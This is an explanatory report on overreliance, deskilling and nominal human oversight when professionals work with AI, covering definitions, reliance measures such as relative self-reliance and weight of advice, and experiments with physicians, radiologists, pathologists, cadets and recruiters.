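# Overreliance, Deskilling and Nominal Human Oversight in AI-Assisted Work

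## How professionals and AI systems divide the work

Overreliance, deskilling and nominal oversight are three problems that can arise when professionals work with artificial intelligence (AI). Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output that a person would have rejected had they made reasonable use of their own judgment and the available checks. Deskilling is the decline of an ability a person once had, because they used AI instead of practising it. Nominal oversight is human review that exists formally but cannot change outcomes because the reviewers lack the necessary information, time, authority or incentives.

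Overreliance, deskilling and nominal oversight are easy to confuse because a single event can fit all three. Suppose a doctor signs off on an AI system's wrong diagnosis. The doctor may have accepted it without looking at the scan, may have looked but lost the skill to read scans well, or may have had only twenty seconds for each patient. The signature looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A warning about the system's error rate could help a doctor who did not bother to look, but not one who had no time.

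Many professionals now use AI at work, though use is much more common in some jobs than in others. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in August 2026, and that 16% used it daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice by early 2026, mostly for reading and paperwork. In that survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Use also varies among people with the same job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most US occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or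 images.

### Three arrangements

The three common ways of dividing a task between a professional and an AI system differ in what happens if the professional does nothing.

When the AI advises and a person decides, the AI's advice has no effect until the person acts. For example, a program might circle a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray for a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. The radiologist can disregard the circle, and it has no effect on the patient until the radiologist writes a report.

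When the AI decides and a person reviews, the decision stands unless the person changes it. For example, if an employer receives 2,000 applications for a job and screening software rejects 1,700, a recruiter can go through the rejected applications and bring some back. If the recruiter is too busy to do this, all 1,700 stay rejected.

In the third arrangement, an agent acts and a person monitors it. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For example, a software developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, edits several files and runs the tests while the developer watches or does other work. The developer can interrupt at any point, but otherwise the agent continues, and some of its actions have already taken effect by the time anyone checks them.

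People move between these arrangements as they get used to a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approval entirely in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn is the period between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from a count of interruptions whether users stepped in at the moments that mattered.

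The longest stretches between human checks are getting longer. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents have since taken on bigger jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finished 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The agents may take much less time than a person would, so whoever monitors them can receive half a day's worth of work to check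 all at once.

Most people who use agents still limit what they can do unsupervised. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Developers are also selective about which tasks they give to AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

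### A benefits office

The running example is an imaginary benefits office whose caseworkers decide claims for help with rent. Until a few years ago, a caseworker read the whole file (the application form, the payslips, the tenancy agreement) and worked out whether the claimant qualified and for how much. Now an AI system reads the file first. It puts a recommendation to approve, refuse or request more documents at the top of the caseworker's screen, with an amount and a two-line reason. The caseworker can accept the recommendation with one click, or enter a different decision and explain it. Either way, the letter to the claimant goes out in the caseworker's name.

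Officially, the AI advises and a person decides, since no claim moves until someone clicks. But the office could shift towards having the AI decide and a person review, without anyone changing a rule. If each caseworker has sixty files to clear in a day, and accepting a recommendation takes one second while disagreeing takes ten minutes, the recommendation becomes the default outcome.

### Trust and reliance

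*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, a person's attitude towards a system, from reliance, the behaviour of following the system's output in a particular decision. It points out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office may think the system is poor but accept its recommendations because there are forty files left to finish that afternoon. A colleague may think the system is excellent but still work out every claim by hand, out of habit or because a supervisor insists.

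In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% of the software developers who responded used AI for at least an hour a day, but under 7% said they trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions. The largest group, 48%, trusted it when they could easily verify the output. A developer may use an AI tool all day but rely on it very little if they test every line. The survey doesn't show how many of that 48% actually verify the output.

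Trust can also occur without reliance. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud while comparing human experts' answers with AI answers. The students trusted the experts more as sources of knowledge but relied more on AI, because there were social barriers to consulting the experts. Interviews of this kind can explain how trust and reliance diverge, but not how often they do.

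A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot measure overreliance. A simple count of accepted recommendations cannot measure it either, because a caseworker who clicks "accept" may have reached the same answer alone. Formal measures of reliance have to account for this possibility.

### Errors, overrides and unaided performance

Automation researchers distinguish two kinds of mistakes people make when working with a machine. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. Suppose a claimant received a single payment of back wages in March, and the system treats it as monthly income and recommends refusing the claim. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, and the claimant gets no help. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose another claimant's file contains a letter about a disabled child, which would entitle the family to a higher amount.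 The system overlooks the letter, so the caseworker doesn't notice it and approves the lower amount.

Errors of omission are probably harder to discover afterwards. An auditor can check a wrong refusal by comparing the recorded recommendation with the payslips, but has to read the whole file to find an overlooked letter, because there is no recommendation about it to check.

The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* recounts classic flight simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking them. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the mistake was available. That rate is specific to those simulators and tasks and shouldn't be assumed for office work, but the studies suggest that neither professional training nor access to the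 right information is enough to prevent such errors.

An error of commission is overreliance only if the professional had a reasonable way of seeing that the AI system's advice was wrong. If a caseworker follows a recommendation to refuse a claim, and the refusal is wrong because the claimant's payslips never reached the file, the caseworker is not at fault because they could not reasonably have spotted the error.

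An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from what the AI recommended. It may be total, as when a caseworker approves a claim that the system recommended refusing, or partial, as when the caseworker accepts a recommended approval but corrects the amount. Organisations like to count overrides because their software records them automatically, but the count doesn't indicate whether the overrides were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and caseworkers override 50, a rate of 5%. If they correct the 50 wrong recommendations, no errors remain. If they instead replace 50 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, there are 100 errors. Rejecting or ignoring a correct output is called underreliance, and rewarding staff for overriding more often may simply increase it.

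Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the AI. It is hard to judge from normal work, where the results come from the person and the AI together. If the benefits office gets 96% of claims right, the system may account for most of that accuracy. The office could learn how well its caseworkers do alone during an outage, or by removing the recommendation from some files and checking the results.

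A poor unaided result would not by itself establish deskilling, because showing a decline requires an earlier, better result from the same person. A caseworker who joined after the system arrived may never have learned to work out a claim, which is called never-skilling. Physicians seem to worry about trainees in particular. In the American Medical Association's survey, which measured concern rather than skill, 70% were somewhat or very concerned that current medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, and 28% had the same concern about themselves.

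### Where the three worries came from

Worries about overreliance grew out of research on cockpits and control rooms. As autopilots and computer control spread, pilots and plant operators did less of the work by hand and spent more time supervising machines that were usually right. Psychologists began to study how people in that position miss failures and what happens to their skills. In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice operators need for the moments when they must take over. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise later aviation research in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. It found that pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If office work follows the same pattern, caseworkers will still be able to fill in a form long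 after they have lost the ability to notice that something is wrong.

The word "deskilling" became common through the sociology of work, where it refers to a change in jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman argued that employers separate the planning of work from its execution. They split a craft into simple steps, keep the knowledge in the planning office and hire lower-paid workers to carry out the steps. A skilled machinist, for example, used to decide how to cut a part. With a programmable machine tool, someone in an office could make those decisions, and the machinist's job could shrink to loading and watching the machine. Braverman was writing about control over jobs and the wages that go with it. Here, deskilling means a person's loss of ability, and either kind can happen without the other. A machinist whose job has shrunk may still be able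 to cut the part unaided, and a senior doctor may become worse at reading scans while keeping the same salary, title and full control of the clinic.

Concern about nominal oversight came mainly from law. France restricted decisions about people based solely on automated profiling in 1978, and European Union law followed in 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, now restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Because of the word "solely", an organization could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee press a button at the end of the process. The World Economic Forum article recounts that regulators responded by saying that a token review does not count and that human involvement must be meaningful. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of the systems it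 classes as high-risk. Its Article 14 names automation bias, a concern from cockpit research about the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

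## What overreliance is and how it is measured

A person overrelies on AI when they accept a wrong output that they could reasonably have known was wrong. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a right output despite having a reasonable way to know it was right. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones, as far as they could tell the difference.

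The term "overreliance" is older than today's AI systems. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined "misuse" of automation as overreliance on it, and warned that this could lead to biased decisions and monitoring failures.

### Trust, automation bias, complacency and surrender

Overreliance happens in a particular decision, so a person's attitude or habits aren't enough to establish it. A caseworker in the benefits office who accepts sixty correct recommendations in a day hasn't overrelied, while a colleague who consults the system once a month and accepts an obvious mistake has. Attitudes are also only a rough guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system and more willingness to rely on it followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation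 in how often they did so.

Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, but a caseworker can give the system's output too much weight for months and do no harm if the system happens to be right. Overreliance can also have other causes, such as fatigue. Someone who usually weighs the system's advice sensibly may accept a bad recommendation because they are tired and want to go home.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a caseworker who is on the phone to a landlord while the system works through a batch of address changes may not look at the batch. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but the review proposed a single model for both.

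Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the newer term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a specific task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

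Surrender describes how someone reached an answer, so a person can surrender to a correct answer. A person can also overrely without surrendering. For example, a caseworker might calculate the correct amount for a claim, get a different amount from the system, think about it for ten minutes and then accept the system's wrong figure.

### Judging by outcomes or by reasons

Suppose an AI system reads chest scans and is right 99% of the time. It reports that a patient's lungs are clear, and the doctor accepts the report, but the patient turns out to have a tumour. Did the doctor overrely on the system?

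If only the outcome matters, the doctor overrelied on the AI, because its advice was wrong and the doctor followed it. This definition is popular with researchers because it is easy to score, requiring only the AI's recommendation, the person's decision and the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used this definition.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and raises two objections. First, nobody can apply it until the result is known. A patient who went to the best doctor in the world and was unlucky would have made an inappropriate choice. Second, it can classify identical decisions in opposite ways. Suppose a system recommends lending to two applicants with exactly the same details, and a loan officer approves both. If one repays and the other defaults, the officer would have relied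 appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second, although nothing distinguished them at the time.

Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's recommendation when the AI is expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, most of us would call that sensible, even if this is the one time in 100,000 that the AI is wrong.

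A definition based on reasons also has to account for what the doctor could have checked and how much effort that would have taken. The doctor can overrely in one case and not in another, even though the system's 99% record is the same in both. If the tumour is too small for anyone to see on the scan, the doctor did nothing wrong by accepting the report. But the doctor overrelied if the scan on the screen carries another patient's name, because a glance would have been enough to notice it.

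Most cases are less clear. Suppose a second look takes five minutes and would catch half of the system's errors. Since the system is wrong about one patient in 100, the doctor would have to recheck 200 scans to catch one error, which would take nearly 17 hours. That is probably worth it to find a lung tumour, but it wouldn't be to find a misspelt street name in the patient's letter. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar standard for legal AI, under which lawyers must verify a tool's output in proportion to the task and the tool.

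The effort needed to check an answer also depends on what the system shows. Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way through. If it gives only a yes or no, the person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws the route, they only have to see whether the route crosses a wall. Accepting a wrong "yes" is much harder to excuse when the route is shown.

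Judging by reasons requires somebody to decide what was reasonable, usually after learning that the decision was wrong. Mistakes look more obvious in hindsight, and a careless professional can always say that the case was hard. The definition of overreliance at the start of this section therefore combines the two tests. Under that definition, the number of wrong outputs people accepted is an upper limit on overreliance, because some of those errors were impossible to catch.

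### Two measures of reliance

A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation might have got the claim wrong anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that it makes a major ethical difference whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person could not have solved the problem alone. To distinguish these cases, they have people decide first without help, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answers.

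They leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's advice. If a caseworker refuses a claim, sees that the system also recommends refusing it, and sticks with the refusal, nobody can tell whose judgment the caseworker relied on. The remaining cases give two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases, among those where the person began wrong and the AI was right, in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
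- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases, among those where the person began right and the AI was wrong, in which the person held firm.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to follow the AI's advice and when to rely on their own judgment would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

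Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office goes through 100 old claims in this way, deciding only whether to approve or refuse each one:

| Caseworker's first answer | System's recommendation | Claims | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

The caseworker switched in 12 of the 20 claims where switching was right, so their relative AI reliance is 60%. They kept their own answer in 6 of the 8 claims where they were right and the system was wrong, so their relative self-reliance is 75%. A simple count would show that they accepted 4 of the system's 10 wrong recommendations, but in 2 of those 4 they had made the same mistake before seeing the recommendation.

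The caseworker got 78 claims right alone and 88 with the system's help, but the system alone would have got 90. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The caseworker would have met this standard by switching in 15 of the 20 claims instead of 12, for a total of 91. The standard applies to results over many cases, so someone can fail it while making sensible decisions in most of them.

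In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who saw no explanations had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%, so their main problem was ignoring good advice.

Relative self-reliance comes close to measuring overreliance, because a person who began with the right answer has shown that they could reach it. But the first answer may have been a guess, in which case switching to the advice of a very accurate system was reasonable even though the advice was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of event, a correct first judgment overturned by wrong advice, to measure automation bias among pathologists. We can't tell from the event alone which tendency or circumstance produced it.

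Some decisions are amounts, with no simple right or wrong. For these, Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure called the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice, divided by how far apart they were to begin with:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a caseworker first calculates £400 a month in rent support, the system recommends £600 and the caseworker settles on £500, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the caseworker ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the caseworker's first figure is the same as the system's. It also doesn't show whether the caseworker was right to change the figure, because the weight is 0.5 whether the claimant was entitled to £400 or £600.

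All these measures require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, which limits their use. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many jobs the advice is there from the start. In the benefits office, the recommendation is already at the top of the screen when the caseworker opens the file. Asking for a first answer can also change what people do next, because they may become attached to it. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* had people decide before they saw the advice. Their results may therefore understate how much people rely on AI at work, where many never form a view of their own.

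If staff don't record their own answer before seeing the AI's, an organisation can still measure how often they accept correct outputs and how often they catch wrong ones, and it needs both numbers.

### How less overreliance can mean worse work

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. Each decision has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation corrects it and rejecting a right one creates a mistake. Suppose also that a careful reader could have caught all 100 errors, so accepting any of them counts as overreliance.

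| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| A reviewer | 70 | 20 | 910 |
| A sceptic | 20 | 150 | 830 |

The reviewer corrects 30 errors and creates 20, so the number of correct decisions rises by 10. The sceptic corrects 80 errors but creates 150, so it falls by 70. The sceptic overrelies on only 20% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 70% for the reviewer, but still makes 80 more mistakes. Right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, so rejecting even a small share of them creates many errors. When there are only two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The reviewer's overrides are right 60% of the time and the sceptic's 35%.

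*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A simplified version can show whether the sceptic is worse than the reviewer at spotting errors or just rejects too many recommendations. The reviewer rejected 50 recommendations. If all 50 had been wrong, the reviewer would have made 950 correct decisions, so the reviewer lost 50 correct decisions by rejecting too few recommendations and another 40 by choosing badly which to reject. The sceptic rejected 230. Even if these had included all 100 wrong recommendations, the other 130 would have been right, leaving 870 correct decisions. The sceptic therefore lost 130 correct decisions by rejecting too many recommendations and, like the reviewer, 40 by choosing badly. By this measure,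 the sceptic would benefit more from accepting more recommendations than from training in spotting errors.

Guo and colleagues developed their framework partly because the usual way of measuring overreliance produces contradictions. In some experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more. But most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which researchers would normally call overreliance and try to correct by encouraging people to follow the AI less. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. They define overreliance as siding with the AI in these cases more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would. This definition applies to a series of decisions, so it can't establish whether someone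 overrelied on a particular occasion.

The number of recommendations a person accepts or overrides is a poor guide to overreliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who accepts two-thirds of its recommendations. The person's accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

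*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which three interventions each reduced overreliance in at least some versions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Appropriate-reliance scores can also improve without anyone getting better at spotting errors, because if a system is usually right, people can raise their score just by agreeing with it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

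The 1,000-case example also gives all mistakes equal weight, though in practice they are rarely equally bad. Suppose the system's errors are all refusals of families who qualify for help, and the mistakes people make by overriding it are all payments to people who don't qualify. Compared with the reviewer, the sceptic prevents 50 more wrongful refusals but makes 130 more wrongful payments. The office should prefer the sceptic if a wrongful refusal does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Many people would put the figure higher for a family facing eviction. Before setting a target for overreliance, an office has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake does.

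When a task has more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output doesn't guarantee a right decision. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right. When it is wrong, they classify the image themselves, and Avery gets 80% of those images right while Blake gets 50%. Overall, Avery scores 82% and Blake 55%, although they rely on the AI equally well. So appropriate reliance can't make up for weak unaided performance.

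### Is it rational to defer to a better system?

If a system is much better than the person using it, perhaps the person should just do what it recommends. Applied to the doctor and the chest scans, the argument has four premises:

1. The doctor's aim is to get as many diagnoses right as possible.
2. The system is right more often than the doctor.
3. When the two disagree, the doctor has no information about this patient that would help to show which of them is right.
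4. Getting that information would cost more than it is worth.

If all four are true, the doctor should follow the system every time they disagree.

Arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose a doctor working alone can correctly tell whether a tumour is present in 80% of patients, and the system can in 99%. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor will misdiagnose 200 and the system 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both misdiagnose 2 patients and will disagree on 206. The system will be right in 198 of those 206 cases, or 96%. A doctor who always accepts the system's answer will replace 8 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, but cannot know which 8.

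Several researchers who worry about reliance accept that deferring to a better system can be reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues write that if an AI's errors are all random and it is better on average, people should always rely on it as far as performance goes. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. But a doctor who always defers can never do better than the system alone. Guo and colleagues therefore treat always following the better party as a minimum. A person can improve on the system only by using information about the case to decide when to depart from its advice.

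Errors are often correlated, so the doctor and the system may tend to be wrong about the same patients. When they disagree, the system is right 95% of the time if none of its 10 errors are among the doctor's 200, and every time if all of them are. Either way, a doctor who knows nothing more about the patient should still defer to the system. The overlap does make their agreement less reassuring, because two readers who make the same mistakes will confirm each other's errors.

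A bigger problem is that the system's errors are correlated. Ten caseworkers who each misread payslips will probably misread different ones. If one system misreads the payslips of a particular supermarket chain, it can get the claims of all the chain's cashiers in the city wrong. A caseworker who defers may still be acting reasonably on each claim, but if they all defer, nobody will notice the pattern. The office could check for this by having staff decide a sample of claims without the system and compare the results. That would take much less work than asking every caseworker to second-guess every recommendation.

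Unusual cases are a more direct challenge because they put the third premise in doubt. A system's average accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy for a particular patient. Fok and Weld compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 patients have a metal implant that makes the system less accurate. It is correct for 12 of these 20 and 978 of the other 980, so its overall accuracy is still 99%. If the doctor is correct for 80% of patients with implants, as with everyone else, they should trust their own judgment for those 20 and defer to the system on the rest. This would reduce the expected number of errors from 10 to 6.

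This only works if the doctor can recognise the unusual cases and is better at them than the system. People who are proud of their judgment may see too many exceptions. The sceptic in the 1,000-case example treated 230 recommendations as exceptions when only 100 were. The reply is strongest when there is evidence about a specific type of case, such as the system's record on patients with implants, and weakest when the doctor has only a feeling that this patient is different.

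The last reply is that accountability matters as well as accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people have a responsibility for oversight in high-stakes decisions, which a measure of performance leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* describes lawyers' duties to understand a tool's limits and to review its output before relying on it. In the benefits office, the letter goes out in the caseworker's name. A claimant who asks why she was refused needs an answer about her income or her tenancy. The system's 99% accuracy may have given the caseworker good reason to believe the recommendation, but it gives the claimant nothing to correct or appeal against.

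A caseworker can defer to a more accurate system and still be accountable for the decision. The claimant also has an interest in a correct decision, and a caseworker who insists on working alone may refuse her claim by mistake. She can fairly ask that someone be able to find the facts behind the decision, explain them to her and change the result if they are wrong. A caseworker can do all of that while accepting the system's recommendation, provided they have looked at the file.

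## What experiments show about overreliance among professionals

Researchers usually study overreliance with a planted-error test. They choose cases with known answers, attach wrong AI advice to some, and measure how often people follow it. In these tests, wrong advice clearly makes professionals' work worse. Estimates of how often professionals follow it range from under a tenth of the time to half or more, partly because researchers count different things.

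### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six imaginary patients from short descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each patient, alongside their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

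Three reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used it.

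These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three included wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the share of correct first-choice diagnoses fell from about 90% to about 62% in the vignettes with wrong advice.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. Some physicians who followed wrong advice might have misdiagnosed the patient anyway, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to overreliance.

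An earlier experiment at the Boston Consulting Group did include people working without AI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, recounts that the researchers designed a business problem that AI would get wrong. Consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI, but only 60% to 70% of the time with it. Because the problem was designed this way, the result doesn't indicate how often AI makes consultants perform worse in their ordinary work.

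The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

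| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. This study, too, compared right advice with wrong advice and had no condition without advice.

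Smaller studies found a similar pattern. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it did not. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones.

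### Experts who had already formed a view

In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues tested how an AI's answer affects experts who have already judged the case themselves. Twenty-eight experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was a working model, so its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often well off on the rest.

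Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert switched from one side of 25% to the other to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies.

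The 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram results, because the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the AI could not have led the expert from a right answer to a wrong one. If the expert was right and the AI wrong in, say, 140 cases, the experts changed to a wrong answer in 27% of them. Some of the 38 changes may also have happened because people don't give the same estimate every time, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI.

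The AI reduced the experts' average error but moved more of their judgments to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when the experts had only ten seconds. A hospital that tracked only the average error would conclude that the system was helping, and could miss the patients whose results had moved to the wrong side of the threshold.

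The ten-second limit didn't change how often the AI led participants to change a right answer to a wrong one (19 times with the limit and 19 without). But the resulting errors were larger with the limit, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it, although this comparison rests on few cases. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from the number of patients still waiting.

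Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. Because the AI was often wrong, such experienced experts would probably have done better to vary the weights more from image to image.

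### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

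Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. Participants who followed wrong advice could have caught the error, so the experiment fits the definition of overreliance better than most. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

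The cadets also paid more attention than the public to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, whereas the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves need the advice less. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

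### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people pay less attention when the AI they work with is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong maths skills. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew how well each candidate had scored. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and they knew which kind they had.

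The accuracy figures below, calculated from Dell'Acqua's estimates, give little support to the claim that better AI makes people worse at their jobs, although the experiment is often cited as proof of it.

| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | about 85% | 74.4% |
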